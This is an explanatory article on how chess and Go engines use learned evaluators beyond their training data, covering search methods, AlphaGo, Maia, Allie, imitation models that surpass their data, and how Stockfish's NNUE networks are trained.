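# What game engines show about learned evaluators used beyond their training distribution

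## What is a learned evaluator, and what counts as using it beyond its training data?

A game engine is a program that plays a board game such as chess or Go. It chooses a move by searching ahead through possible moves and replies, scoring the positions at the end of each sequence, and combining those scores. The evaluator is the function that gives a position a numerical score without looking further ahead. For most of the history of computer chess, programmers wrote evaluators by hand. The strongest engines now use evaluators learned from data, such as game results or the scores that a search gave to millions of positions.

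A learned evaluator's training distribution is the kinds of positions in its training data and how often each kind occurs. Engines routinely use evaluators outside this distribution, because they play better than whatever produced the data and because their searches reach positions that no sensible game would contain. This usually works but occasionally fails badly. The same issue arises with language models. Developers train them against a reward model, a network that has learned from human or AI judgements how to score answers, and the language model may become more capable than the people who supplied those judgements.

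### Why an engine needs an evaluator

Every position in chess or Go has a fixed result under perfect play. A program could in principle find that result without estimating anything, by following every line to the end of the game, but there are far too many lines to follow. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives chess about 35 legal moves per position and 80 moves per game, and Go about 250 and 150. That makes roughly 10^123 possible sequences of moves in chess and 10^360 in Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports matches in which the chess engine Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, or 4.2 billion a minute. At 35 legal moves per position, a tree of all chess moves exceeds 4.2 billion positions at the seventh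 move, counting each side's moves separately.

So the program stops searching early and uses the evaluator to judge the position instead of playing out the rest of the game. In the Stockfish of 2016, the evaluator was a weighted sum. Programmers chose features such as material, pawn structure and king safety and gave each a weight, and the program added up the results. A value network is a neural network that estimates the expected result of the game, from +1 for a certain win to −1 for a certain loss. Large value networks are slow. Stockfish and most other top chess engines use an NNUE (efficiently updatable neural network), a much smaller evaluator that runs fast on ordinary processors. Some programs add a policy network, which gives each legal move a probability of being chosen. The search uses these probabilities to decide which moves to examine first.

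### One move with alpha-beta search

In a simplified chess position, White is to move and has only two moves, A and B. Black has two replies to each. The evaluator scores positions in pawns from White's side, so +0.5 means White is half a pawn better off.

After A, the evaluator returns +0.6 for Black's first reply and +0.2 for the other. Black will pick the reply that is worse for White, so A is worth +0.2. This rule is called minimax. The program takes the highest score where White chooses and the lowest where Black chooses, and carries the result up the tree, level by level, to the position on the board.

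Then the program tries B, and the first reply scores −0.9. It can drop B without scoring the other reply, because Black can already hold White to −0.9 there, while A guarantees White +0.2. This is called alpha-beta pruning, after the two bounds that the program keeps, which are the scores that White and Black can each already count on. It gives the same result as full minimax but leaves fewer positions to score. How many fewer depends on the order of the moves. With 35 moves in every position, a tree four moves deep ends in 1.5 million positions. If the program always tries the best move first, it needs to score only about 2,450 of them. Engines therefore put a lot of effort into guessing a good order, for instance by running a shallower search first.

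Engines also skip lines on less certain grounds. slama.dev's *NNUEs, and Where to Find Them*, a hobby programmer's account of building the chess engine Prokopakop, describes futility pruning. If the evaluator rates a calm position as hopeless, the engine skips moves that capture nothing, because they are unlikely to rescue it. The evaluator thus affects which lines the search examines as well as how they score, so an error in it can exclude a good move from the search.

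A raw score can be badly wrong if a line stops in the middle of an exchange. Suppose the last move is White's queen taking a pawn that another Black pawn defends. On a count of material, White has won a pawn, but Black can take the queen, worth about nine pawns, on the next move. A score near +1 should therefore have been near −8. According to Silver and colleagues, engines with handwritten evaluators treat the raw score as accurate only in "quiet" positions, ones with no unresolved captures or checks. At the end of each line, the engine therefore runs a quiescence search, a narrow extra search that plays out the captures and calls the evaluator once the position is quiet. Either side may stop capturing at any point in this search, since neither has to enter a losing exchange.

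### The same decision with Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows its tree one position at a time. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes the version below, which comes from AlphaGo Zero, a Go program by the AI company DeepMind. For every move in the tree, the program stores a probability P from the policy network, the number of times n the search has gone through that move, and the average Q of all the evaluations below it.

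Each round begins with selection. From the position on the board, the program follows the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

where N is the total count for all moves from that position and c is a constant that sets how much the search explores. The added term is large for moves that the policy network favours and the search has rarely tried, and it shrinks as n grows. The program repeats this choice at each level until it comes to a position outside the tree. It then adds that position (expansion) and runs the network on it once, which yields probabilities for the next moves and a value (evaluation). Finally it goes back up the line, adds one to each n and averages the new value into each Q, with the sign reversed at alternate levels because a good position for one player is a bad one for the other.

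Here is a made-up case with three moves, 16 rounds already done, and c set to 1:

| Move | P | n | Q | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 12 | +0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 4/13 = 0.28 |
| B | 0.3 | 3 | +0.05 | 0.05 + 0.3 × 4/4 = 0.35 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.40 | −0.40 + 0.1 × 4/2 = −0.20 |

The next round goes to B, even though A has the better average, because the search has barely explored B. Suppose the new position under B evaluates to −0.55. B's average falls to −0.10 and its selection score to 0.15, so the following round goes to A. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the highest visit count. The AlphaGo team chose the visit count over the highest average because a few outlier evaluations affect it less.

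The budget is the number of positions, or visits, the program examines before it chooses a move. MCTS programs with big networks get few visits. AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero for chess, shogi and Go, examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish, which used alpha-beta search, examined 70 million. In alpha-beta search, the evaluator's output for a single end position can determine a move's score, while MCTS averages the outputs for all the positions it has examined below that move.

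### Self-play and Elo ratings

Self-play means training on games that a program plays against itself. In AlphaGo Zero, MCTS chose the moves for both sides. The final result became the label for every position in the game, and the network was trained to predict both that result and the move probabilities from the search. The updated network guided the search in later games, and the cycle repeated.

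Researchers measure the outcome in Elo points, a rating scale on which only differences matter. A player rated d points higher should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, with a draw counting as half. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%. In the tournament that Silver and colleagues ran for AlphaGo Zero, the bare network, playing its most probable move without search, was rated 3,055. The same program with search was rated 5,185. By the formula, the bare network would win about one game in 200,000. That is too rare to check by playing the two against each other, so the gap has to be estimated from their results against opponents of intermediate strength. Elo also assumes that one number describes a player's strength against everybody, but a program with a very high rating can still lose repeatedly to one particular opponent that most others beat.

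### The rules of Go, as far as they matter here

In Go, Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones don't move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opponent's group captures it and takes it off the board.

An eye is an empty point, or a small pocket of empty points, that a group encloses. If a surrounded group has only one eye, the opponent can capture it by filling all the outside liberties and then playing inside the eye. Players call a group with two separate eyes alive, because the opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. A surrounded group that cannot make two eyes is dead, unless it can capture some of the stones around it. When two such groups surround each other, survival usually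 depends on which has more liberties.

In some Go positions, the players could keep capturing one stone from each other forever. The ko rule forbids recapturing immediately, so a player must first move elsewhere. Superko is broader and forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board.

A game of Go ends when both players pass. People then agree on which stones are dead and remove them, and each side counts its remaining stones plus the empty points it surrounds. Programs in training can't make such an agreement, so AlphaGo Zero trained under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which score the board as it stands and count dead stones as if they were alive.

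### Three gaps between training and use

The AlphaGo paper by Silver and colleagues contains a line of notation that helps to sort out what can go wrong:

v_θ(s) ≈ v^p(s) ≈ v*(s)

Here v_θ(s) is the network's output for position s, v^p(s) is the expected result if both sides play on from s the way the players in the training games did, and v*(s) is the result under perfect play. The engine needs v*, but the training data contain, at best, noisy samples of v^p. If those players were weak, a network can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong about v*. If s is very different from the training positions, the network may not even match v^p.

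One gap, then, is between the search that produces the training labels and the stronger search used in play. The Prokopakop engine generated its training data by playing itself with searches 8 to 12 moves deep, which produced about 500 million positions, 32% of them unique. Its network learned from the evaluations of these shallow searches, but in play it scores the end positions of whatever deeper search the clock allows. Replacing the handwritten evaluator with the network added about 200 Elo points, but that comparison doesn't show how much the shallow labels limited the engine's strength. Self-play does not remove this gap. AlphaZero's training games used 800 rounds of search per move, while its match games against Stockfish allowed up to 4.8 million (80,000 positions a second for one minute), or 6,000 times as many.

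Search also takes an evaluator beyond its training data. Strong chess players rarely leave their queen where a pawn can take it, so their games contain few such positions. A search tree contains many, because the program has to try bad moves to find out that they are bad. The 2016 program DeepChess is an especially clear example. According to Silver and colleagues, it was trained on expert games with capture moves filtered out, then used to evaluate positions at the end of an alpha-beta search. It still played at the level of a strong grandmaster. Engine builders have two remedies. They use quiescence search to keep the evaluator away from unsettled positions, and some also add unusual positions to the training data. For AlphaGo's value network, DeepMind inserted one random legal move into each training game and kept only the position right after it. Prokopakop's training games began with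 one to six random moves.

The remaining gap depends on an opponent who deliberately looks for the evaluator's errors. In ordinary play, the opponent is trying to reach good positions, and reaches ones the evaluator misjudges only by chance. An opponent can instead aim for positions because the evaluator misjudges them. People did this to older chess programs by building up slow attacks whose payoff lay beyond the depth of the search. A more recent example is an adversarial policy, a player trained only to beat one fixed opponent. Such players have beaten superhuman Go programs by luring them into forming a ring of stones. High average accuracy is little protection if the evaluator has a blind spot, a class of positions it misjudges systematically, because an opponent can exploit a systematic error in game after game, unlike a random one.

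Success on one of these tests is weak evidence of success on the others. Those Go programs played far better than any human whose games might have trained them, and they searched millions of strange positions while doing so, but they still lost to the ring attack.

### What each kind of evaluator learned from

Most game engines that reached superhuman play did not use evaluators trained on human-level data.

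| Family | Source of the training signal | People in the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo's first networks | Moves from human games, then results of self-play | Yes, at the first stage |
| NNUE (Stockfish) | Scores from engine searches, later from Leela networks | No |
| AlphaZero-style networks | Results and searches of self-play games | No |
| Reward models | Human or AI judgements of answers | Often |

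The AlphaGo row covers both human and self-play data. Its policy network was first trained on the moves of strong amateurs on an internet Go server, but its value network learned from games that an improved policy network played against itself.

NNUE's training data has changed over time. A Lichess forum post on Stockfish's evaluation describes training on "the evaluations of millions of positions at moderate search depth", meaning an engine's own shallow searches. In June 2021, the volunteer project behind Leela Chess Zero, an open engine in the AlphaZero style, announced in *The importance of open data* (2021) that Stockfish had begun to use a network trained on Leela's data. The notes for Stockfish 18 mention more than 100 billion positions with Leela evaluations, and those for Stockfish 19 mention hundreds of billions, all rescored with a strong Leela network. So a current NNUE is largely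 a small, fast network that imitates a large, slow one that learned from self-play.

Reward models also vary in that they can draw on preferences or on feedback from AI systems. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) covers both in the same chapter.

The term "human-level data" therefore fits AlphaGo's first stage and reward models trained on human judgements. It does not fit NNUE, whose labels came from other programs, or AlphaZero, whose labels began as the results of random play and improved along with the program. Stockfish beats every grandmaster, but this is not evidence that an evaluator can surpass the human labels it was trained on, because Stockfish's evaluator was not trained on human labels.

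## How far has search carried evaluators learned from human games?

Only programs that learned from people can show whether search can take an evaluator past the people it learned from, and there are few of them. AlphaGo is the most famous, but DeepMind mixed human games with self-play at several points, so the contribution of each to its strength has to be separated. Some later programs learned from human games alone, but their builders mostly wanted engines that play like humans and gave them only a little search.

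### AlphaGo's training pipeline

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind began by training a policy network to predict human moves, using a data set of 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games between strong amateurs. On positions held out from training, the network picked the human's move 57% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier program. They also used human games to train a much cruder move predictor, which uses only small local patterns of stones and a few simple rules. It was right 24.2% of the time but took 2 microseconds per move instead of 3 milliseconds. That made it fast enough for rollouts, in which the program plays a position out to the end and records who won.

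DeepMind then trained a copy of the policy network through self-play against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, making moves from won games more likely and moves from lost games less likely. After one day and about 1.3 million games, the new network won more than 80% of its games against the original, a gain of at least 240 points by the Elo formula. Without any search, it also won 85% of its games against Pachi, an open-source program that ran 100,000 simulations per move.

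AlphaGo guided its search with the original, human-imitating network because it worked better there than this stronger one. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is because humans pick from a varied set of promising moves, while a network trained to win concentrates on a single best move. The stronger network instead played the games from which the value network learned.

### Why the value network memorised human games

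DeepMind first trained the value network to predict the winner from positions in the human games. The network memorised results instead of learning to judge positions, so its mean squared error (the average squared difference between the predicted and the actual result) was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on the test games.

The data set contained 29.4 million positions but only 160,000 independent results, one per game. Each game supplied about 184 positions, all with the same result and each differing from the one before by a single stone. A network can lower its training error by recognising a game from its stones and reproducing the result without evaluating the position, but this doesn't help with a new game.

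Keeping one position per game would have removed the duplication but left only 160,000 examples. DeepMind therefore generated more than 30 million games and kept one position from each. The human-imitating network played the first moves, up to a randomly chosen point. After one random move, the self-play network finished the game for both sides, and the result became the label. The value network trained on these positions had a training error of 0.226 and a test error of 0.234. The test errors of 0.37 and 0.234 come from different kinds of games, so they are not quite comparable. The gap between training and test error is better evidence, and it shrank from 0.18 to 0.008.

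This fix changed both the number of games and the players. If correlated positions explain the memorising, the additional games cured it. The change of players helped separately, since AlphaGo played worse when DeepMind tried a value network derived from the human-imitating policy. The distinction between v^p and v* would lead one to expect this, because the results of stronger players should be closer to the results of perfect play.

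The value network also transferred back to human games. On positions from expert games, it predicted the winner more accurately than the fast rollouts at every stage of the game. It was nearly as accurate as rollouts that used the self-play network, with 15,000 times less computation.

### What each part of AlphaGo contributed

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament between versions of AlphaGo with parts removed. Each version had five seconds per move on one machine. Those without the policy network used a simpler pattern-based predictor instead.

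| Policy network | Value network | Rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No (no search) | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |

On the same scale, the best earlier program, Crazy Stone, stood at 1,929, and the European champion Fan Hui at 2,908.

The version rated 2,416 is the most useful here because it had learned only from human moves. Search put it 899 points above the policy network alone and well ahead of every earlier program. It was still 492 points below Fan Hui, which means an expected score of about 6% against him under the Elo formula. Adding the value network, the only part trained on self-play results, raised AlphaGo's rating by 474 points, to within 18 points of his.

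The value network adds 660 points if it goes in before the rollouts and 474 if it goes in after them, so these figures do not give a unique split of the credit. The version rated 2,416 had no learned evaluator. A rollout plays to the end of the game and scores the final board by the rules, so human games influenced only the choice of moves along the way. The evaluator that DeepMind trained on the results of human games is not in the table.

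More search helped too. With the same networks and two seconds per move, going from 1 search thread to 40 raised AlphaGo's rating from 2,203 to 2,890. The first doubling of threads added 190 points and the fifth added 89. The version that beat Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 spread its search over many machines and was rated 3,140. A later version beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, 4–1 in 2016, though it badly misjudged the fourth game.

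### Imitating humans, then adding a little search

Maia is a family of chess networks trained to predict the moves of players at a given rating on the online server Lichess. Each network learned both its policy output and its value output from human games, which makes Maia a cleaner test than AlphaGo.

Without search, networks trained to imitate strong human players tend to be weaker than those players. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the strongest Maia chess network, trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays hundreds of Elo points below them, except in bullet chess, where players have little time to calculate. In Go, networks trained on masters' games reached only a middling expert level on public servers. A likely reason for the gap is that strong players work through variations before moving, while a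 network that runs once per move has to predict the result of that calculation without doing it.

Jacob and colleagues added search to the strongest Maia, running MCTS with only 50 playouts per move on its own policy and values. They did the same in Go with a network they had trained on about 73,000 professional games. For each setting, the network with search played 1,000 games against the same network without it. They also varied the exploration constant c. A lower c gives the evaluations more weight relative to the policy network.

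| c | Chess: score against raw network | Chess: human moves predicted | Go: score against raw network | Go: human moves predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% |
| 10 | 72.2% | 53.6% | 73.2% | 58.1% |
| 5 | 79.5% | 54.0% | 80.5% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 54.3% | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| 1 | 92.2% | 53.8% | 94.6% | 58.1% |
| 0.5 | 94.4% | 52.4% | 96.4% | 57.1% |

The best scores correspond to about 490 Elo points in chess and 570 in Go. The programs got stronger as the search relied more on the human-trained values, so those values contained information that the policy alone did not use. With most settings, the search also made the program play more like a human. For the strongest Maia, this gain was 0.8 percentage points in three-minute games and 2.2 in fifteen-minute games with extra time per move. The larger gain in slow games fits the idea that the imitators lacked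 calculation without search.

Jacob and colleagues tested Maia with search against Maia without it and played no games against people, so the result is weak evidence of its strength against other opponents. If Maia without search is hundreds of points weaker than the players it copies, a gain of 490 points could leave it about level with them or somewhat ahead. To keep the Go network from overfitting to game results, a problem that also arose with AlphaGo, Jacob and colleagues cut the weight of the value error in training to one hundredth.

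Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, did test against people. Their program, Allie, is a language-model-style network that reads a game as a sequence of moves and predicts the next move, how long a human would think about it, and who will win. It learned from 91 million Lichess blitz games, in which each side has a few minutes for the whole game. This gave the value output about three times as many separate results as AlphaGo's self-play games. The value output learned to predict results well enough to guide a search, which suggests that DeepMind's trouble in 2016 came from having too few human games, not from the games being human.

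Allie searches longer where it predicts a human would think longer, with an average of 50 rollouts per move. Over 7,483 games against 2,412 people rated from 1000 to 2600, its strength differed from its opponents' by 49 Elo points on average. It played close to evenly against players rated around 2500, higher than 99.6% of Lichess users, while the versions without search did clearly worse against them.

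An evaluator trained only on human results can compete with very strong players when combined with a very small search. But Allie was designed to match its opponents rather than beat them, and its training data included games at about their level. The experiment shows that search can raise an imitator to about the level of the best players in its data, but it was not designed to test whether search can exceed that level.

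### KataGo's human-trained network

KataGo is an open-source Go program whose main networks learned from self-play. In July 2024 its developers released a separate network, which KataGo's *Extra Networks* describes as trained on a large number of human games to predict moves by players of all ranks and periods. A user can set it to predict the likely move of a beginner, a strong amateur or a professional from a particular year.

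This network does not appear to provide the missing test. The release history headed by KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) includes example settings, from August 2024, that combine it with search for "very strong (possibly mildly-superhuman) play" with some human style. But the program loads the human network alongside its usual one, which was trained by self-play, and according to the notes the human network is "NOT a replacement" for it. The usual network therefore appears to supply the values, while the human network biases the choice of moves. An advanced user can run the human network by itself, but the remark about superhuman play does not refer to that arrangement.

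The remark is also a developer's impression, given without match results. At most it is evidence that a search can keep a human style and still play at or above the top human level when its evaluator comes from self-play. In 2016, AlphaGo similarly combined human-like move suggestions with values from self-play. According to the notes, the human network without search is like a top player's first instinct "with no reading", and its predictions get less accurate at the highest ranks for that reason.

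### How imitators can outplay their teachers without search

A program trained on human games can surpass its sources without search. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained several chess models, called ChessFormer, each only on Lichess games by players below a certain rating. The models read games as plain text, never saw a board, were never given the rules, and did no search. "Transcendence" means scoring better than the best of the players who produced the model's data.

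The method relies on the sampling temperature, a number τ that controls how closely the model's choices follow its predicted probabilities. The program usually raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1, the probabilities stay the same. When τ is near zero, the program almost always plays the move it rates most likely.

Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a position and the rest split evenly among six blunders, 10% each. A model that imitates these players perfectly plays the best move 40% of the time at temperature τ = 1, 73% of the time at τ = 0.5, and almost always as τ approaches zero. Low temperature acts as a majority vote, and each blunder gets few votes because the players who go wrong do so in different ways.

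Zhang and colleagues prove that an exact imitator at temperature τ = 1 can't beat the best player in its data when all the players contribute equally to every position, because its average score is the average of theirs. They also prove that lowering the temperature is enough for it to beat the best player in some idealised cases. One is a single player who usually makes the right move but sometimes picks one at random. Another is a group whose members are each good at different positions and play randomly elsewhere.

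Each model played 300 games against weak settings of Stockfish to establish its rating. At a temperature of 0.001, the model trained on players rated up to 1000 reached about 1450, and the one trained on players rated up to 1300 reached about 1500. Most of the benefit of lowering the temperature came from a small number of positions. On average, it raised the chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by only 2.15 percentage points, but in some positions the gain was more than 5. Weak players often play sensibly until they make one large mistake, and a low temperature, which works like a vote among the players, removes many of those mistakes.

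The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues propose that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player with random errors added, but that a 1500-rated player does not resemble a 2000-rated player with random errors added. Consistent with this, they found that human moves in common positions varied less as the rating limit rose. The evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from three models and the variety could be measured only in openings, early middlegames and endgames, as most other positions occur once. But the Maia networks show the same pattern. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest ones, at low temperature, seem to outperform the players they imitate, while the strongest falls short of its players.

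### When the players share a mistake

Voting works only if mistakes are independent. If 60% of players in the earlier example made the same blunder, an imitator at τ = 1 would still find the best move 40% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.5 would reduce that to 31%, and near zero the program would always blunder, making it worse than the average player.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, show how much a model can gain from experts whose errors are independent. They simulated experts who each knew a random portion of a set of fictional facts and were wrong about the rest, each in a different way. When each expert knew only 20% of the facts, a language model trained on data from 100 such experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature zero, but at temperature 1 it stayed close to the experts' own accuracy. The simulation made the errors independent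 by design, however. Abreu and colleagues point out that real non-experts often share misconceptions, so a majority vote can't be relied on.

They describe another route that tolerates shared misconceptions. A model can learn from whoever knows the subject, provided that people write more about what they understand than about what they don't. Given two experts, a and b, the model can beat both only if a's advantage over b correlates positively, across questions, with how much more likely a is than b to be the one answering. Chess may satisfy this in a few places, such as specialised openings that mostly experts play. In ordinary positions, though, everybody has to move, whether or not they understand the position.

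These results concern choosing moves or answers. Shared mistakes affect a value network more, because training by squared error pushes its output towards the average result in each kind of position rather than the most common one. Random errors cancel as the number of games grows, but errors that players make regularly stay in the average. Suppose that human players win a certain theoretically won endgame 60% of the time and draw the rest. With +1 for a win and 0 for a draw, the network should learn a value of +0.6, and a billion more games would only make that estimate more precise. Suppose also that they win another endgame 70% of the time because it is hard to defend, though perfect defence draws it. The network will rate the drawn endgame above the won one. Search can correct this if it reads far enough into both endgames to find their true results. Otherwise it will steer towards the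 drawn one.

### How much the human games were worth

Adding search raised the ratings of programs that learned only from human games by roughly 500 to 900 Elo points. The largest gain came from a version of AlphaGo that had no value network and scored positions by playing them out. The smaller gains came from human-trained evaluators with 50 playouts per move. In the tests against people, search brought the programs up to about the level of the best players in their data.

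The programs known to have clearly passed that level used self-play to train their evaluators. AlphaGo used human games to learn which moves its search should consider, and self-play to train the value network that judged positions. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger still without human games, so they were not necessary even for learning which moves to consider.

None of this shows a limit on how strong search can make a human-trained evaluator. Maia and Allie searched only about 50 positions per move, a tiny fraction of AlphaZero's budget. AlphaGo's rating kept rising as DeepMind added hardware, though more slowly each time. An obvious experiment would be to give Allie's value network, trained on the results of 91 million human games, a search thousands of times larger and match it against players stronger than any in its training data.

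## How do chess engines get deep play from a small network trained on shallow searches?

Stockfish's evaluator is a small network that first learned from short searches, and a far larger search uses it in play. In that respect, Stockfish resembles Allie's network with a search thousands of times larger. But programs produced the labels for Stockfish's network, so its example shows only the effect of going from a shallow search to a deep one.

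### From shogi to Stockfish

NNUE comes from shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. In 2018 most of the strongest shogi programs used a linear evaluator, which stored a learned weight for each arrangement of three pieces and added up the weights of the arrangements on the board. After a move, the program only had to subtract the weights that no longer applied and add the new ones. But a weighted sum can't represent that an arrangement is useful in some situations and not in others. Large neural networks can, but most shogi programs that used them needed graphics processors and scored positions in batches. Batching suits alpha-beta search badly, because the search needs one position's score before it can decide what to look at next.

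In *EUNN*, Nasu (2018) proposed a neural network that keeps the linear evaluator's fast update and runs on an ordinary processor, one position at a time. Nasu chose its size so that a program could examine about as many positions per second as before.

Shogi programmers had been using Stockfish's search for about five years and had almost nothing to offer in return, according to YaneuraOu's *Stockfish NNUE* (2020), a guide by the developer of a leading shogi engine. In 2019 Hisayori Noda, another shogi programmer, built NNUE into Stockfish as a proof of concept, and Stockfish adopted it on 6 August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports that the network beat the handwritten evaluator by 93 Elo points over 60,000 fast games on one processor thread, and by 89 points over 40,000 slower games on eight. The network won despite roughly halving the number of positions the engine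 could examine per second.

### What the network computes

The first Stockfish NNUE network had four layers, as described in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Stockfish NNUE*. Its inputs were yes-or-no facts such as "my king is on g1 and there is a black knight on e5". There were two sets of 41,024 inputs, one for each king. Each set had an input for every combination of king square, piece type, colour and piece square, plus a few left over from shogi. Almost all the inputs were off at any moment. Even with all 32 pieces on the board, only 30 were on in each set, one for each piece other than the kings.

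Each input has a column of 256 weights. The first layer adds up the columns of the inputs that are on, which gives 256 sums for each king. The network places the sums for the side to move before the opponent's, so their order encodes whose turn it is, and clips each sum to a fixed range. The resulting 512 numbers feed two layers of 32 units and then a single output. The engine converts this output to its own evaluation scale and shows it to users in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn.

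When a knight moves, one input in each set goes off and another goes on. The program keeps the old sums and applies

new sums = old sums − columns switched off + columns switched on

The saving is easy to count:

| Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|
| First layer, multiplying every input | 2 × 41,024 × 256 ≈ 21 million |
| First layer, adding only the columns that are on | 2 × 30 × 256 = 15,360 |
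| First layer, updating after a knight move | 2 × 2 × 256 = 1,024 |
| All later layers | 512 × 32 + 32 × 32 + 32 = 17,440 |

A capture changes three columns per set instead of two. A king move takes the most computation, because every input in that king's set includes the king's square. The program then has to rebuild that half from up to 30 columns, or 7,680 additions.

The shortcut works only for the first layer. After the clipping, a change in a few sums can affect every number in the later layers, so the program recalculates those layers in full. Nasu kept them small for this reason and used 8-bit whole numbers, which a processor can multiply many at a time. Whole numbers also keep the first-layer updates exact. In Abildskov's *Tactics in training data*, a 2021 forum thread among engine programmers, Connor McMonigle, who wrote the engine Seer, points out that adding and then subtracting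 the same decimal fraction on a computer doesn't always restore the original number. These rounding errors can build up over the millions of updates in one search.

### The training target

Each training example has a position, the score a search gave it, and the result of the game it came from. The trainer combines the last two into a target:

target = λ · σ(search score / s) + (1 − λ) · game result

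The result is 1 for a win by the side to move, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns a score into an expected result between 0 and 1, and the constant s sets how steep the curve is. The weight λ, which comes from a formula used in the shogi program elmo, sets how much the search score counts relative to the game result.

For example, if s = 400 and λ = 0.7, a position that the search scored at +120 centipawns gives σ(120/400) = 0.574. If the side to move went on to lose, the target is 0.7 × 0.574 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.402. A draw would have made it 0.552 and a win 0.702. If the network currently outputs +200, σ converts that to 0.622. The squared error against the loss target of 0.402 is about 0.05, and training adjusts the weights to lower the output.

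A single lost game is weak evidence about a position, but the network trains on many similar positions. If the side to move scores only 45% on average in positions that a short search rates at +120 centipawns, the targets average 0.537, which corresponds to about +60. The game results give the network some information from beyond the depth of the labelling search.

The σ function also makes training concentrate on close positions, which is useful because an engine rarely needs an exact measure of a winning advantage. With s = 400, going from 0 to +200 centipawns raises the expected result by 0.12, while going from +800 to +1,000 raises it by only 0.04.

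Developers have used different values of λ. A Leela contributor who trained an NNUE on Leela's data in April 2021 set λ to 1, so game results played no part, according to the command printed in Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021). Training for a Stockfish network from March 2023 started with λ at 1 and ended with it at 0.7. In Apostol's *NNUE training set generation*, another 2021 forum thread, McMonigle reports that an engine can go through only a few rounds of retraining on its own evaluations before the process becomes unstable, while mixing in game results from fresh self-play allows many more. This report is based on one programmer's experience and gives no figures.

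### Where the search scores came from

A generator produced Stockfish's first training labels by playing the engine against itself at a fixed, modest depth and recording positions and scores. Nobody had worked out the best training setup. The 2020 guide by YaneuraOu lists the search depth, the number of positions, the balance between openings and endgames, and the choice of loss function as things shogi programmers still did not understand well.

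Programmers in Abildskov's thread used search depths between 2 and 12. Jonathan Kreuzer labelled positions at depth 6 and found depth 4 "about as good". The developer of the engine Minic used depths 8 to 12 and produced 3 million positions an hour on 16 threads, which is about a fiftieth of a second of thread time per position, including the time spent playing the games. A one-minute search on a single thread takes about 3,000 times as long.

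The switch to Leela's data in June 2021 brought only a small immediate gain. *Dev Builds » 20210614-0724* (JWmer, 2021), the note that accompanied the code change, reports +3.6 Elo in fast games and +2.7 in slower ones, each with an error margin almost as large as the gain. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the labels, because the developers also skipped more positions than in their previous run with this data and forgot to adjust the scale of the scores. But it gives no sign that the old labels had been holding Stockfish back much at that point. The new data's value seems to have grown with later networks and larger data sets, and the Stockfish developers call Leela's data "essential" for training in their notes for version 17.

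### Why the engine plays better than its labels

Suppose White can win a rook by a manoeuvre that takes 14 plies, where a ply is one move by one side. A depth-8 search doesn't reach the rook's capture, so it labels the position as equal, and a network that learned this label perfectly would also score it as equal. In a game, the engine searches 25 plies from the same position, and some of its lines complete the manoeuvre, leaving White a rook ahead. The network was trained on many positions with an extra rook and scores these correctly. Minimax carries the high score back to the position on the board, and White plays the manoeuvre.

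The network's evaluation of the original position was wrong both before and after the search. The engine still found the right move because it needed the network's evaluations only for later positions, where the advantage was already visible. Shallow labels can therefore support deep play if they are about right for positions where little remains to be calculated and the search reaches such positions.

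The labels also reflect some search. A network that predicts the outcome of an 8-ply search gives a rough estimate of what lies 8 plies beyond the end of each line the engine searches. Developers can then use the improved engine to label new data. A contributor to the forum thread *On the design of NNUE and possible ML approaches for evaluation* argues that a new network trained on the scores the old one reached by searching may well evaluate positions better. However, a small network can learn only part of what a search finds, because it evaluates a position without looking at any moves.

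In *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller measured how much a little search helps in endgames for which tables of perfect play exist. In endings with a rook against a pawn, Stockfish 15.1 with practically no search chose a move that gave up the win in 3.6% of won positions and the draw in 4.1% of drawn ones. Searching at most 400 positions greatly reduced these errors. The 3.6% and 4.1% figures may overstate the network's errors, because the researchers capped Stockfish's rating at 2850, which weakens its choice of moves.

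### Matching the training positions to the search

All this depends on the network being accurate at the ends of the lines, so engineers try to train it on the kinds of positions whose scores the search will use. Quiescence search helps match those positions to the training data by trying captures at the end of each line. The network still scores some unsettled positions, because the engine scores a position before trying its captures, but the engine keeps that score only if no capture improves on it.

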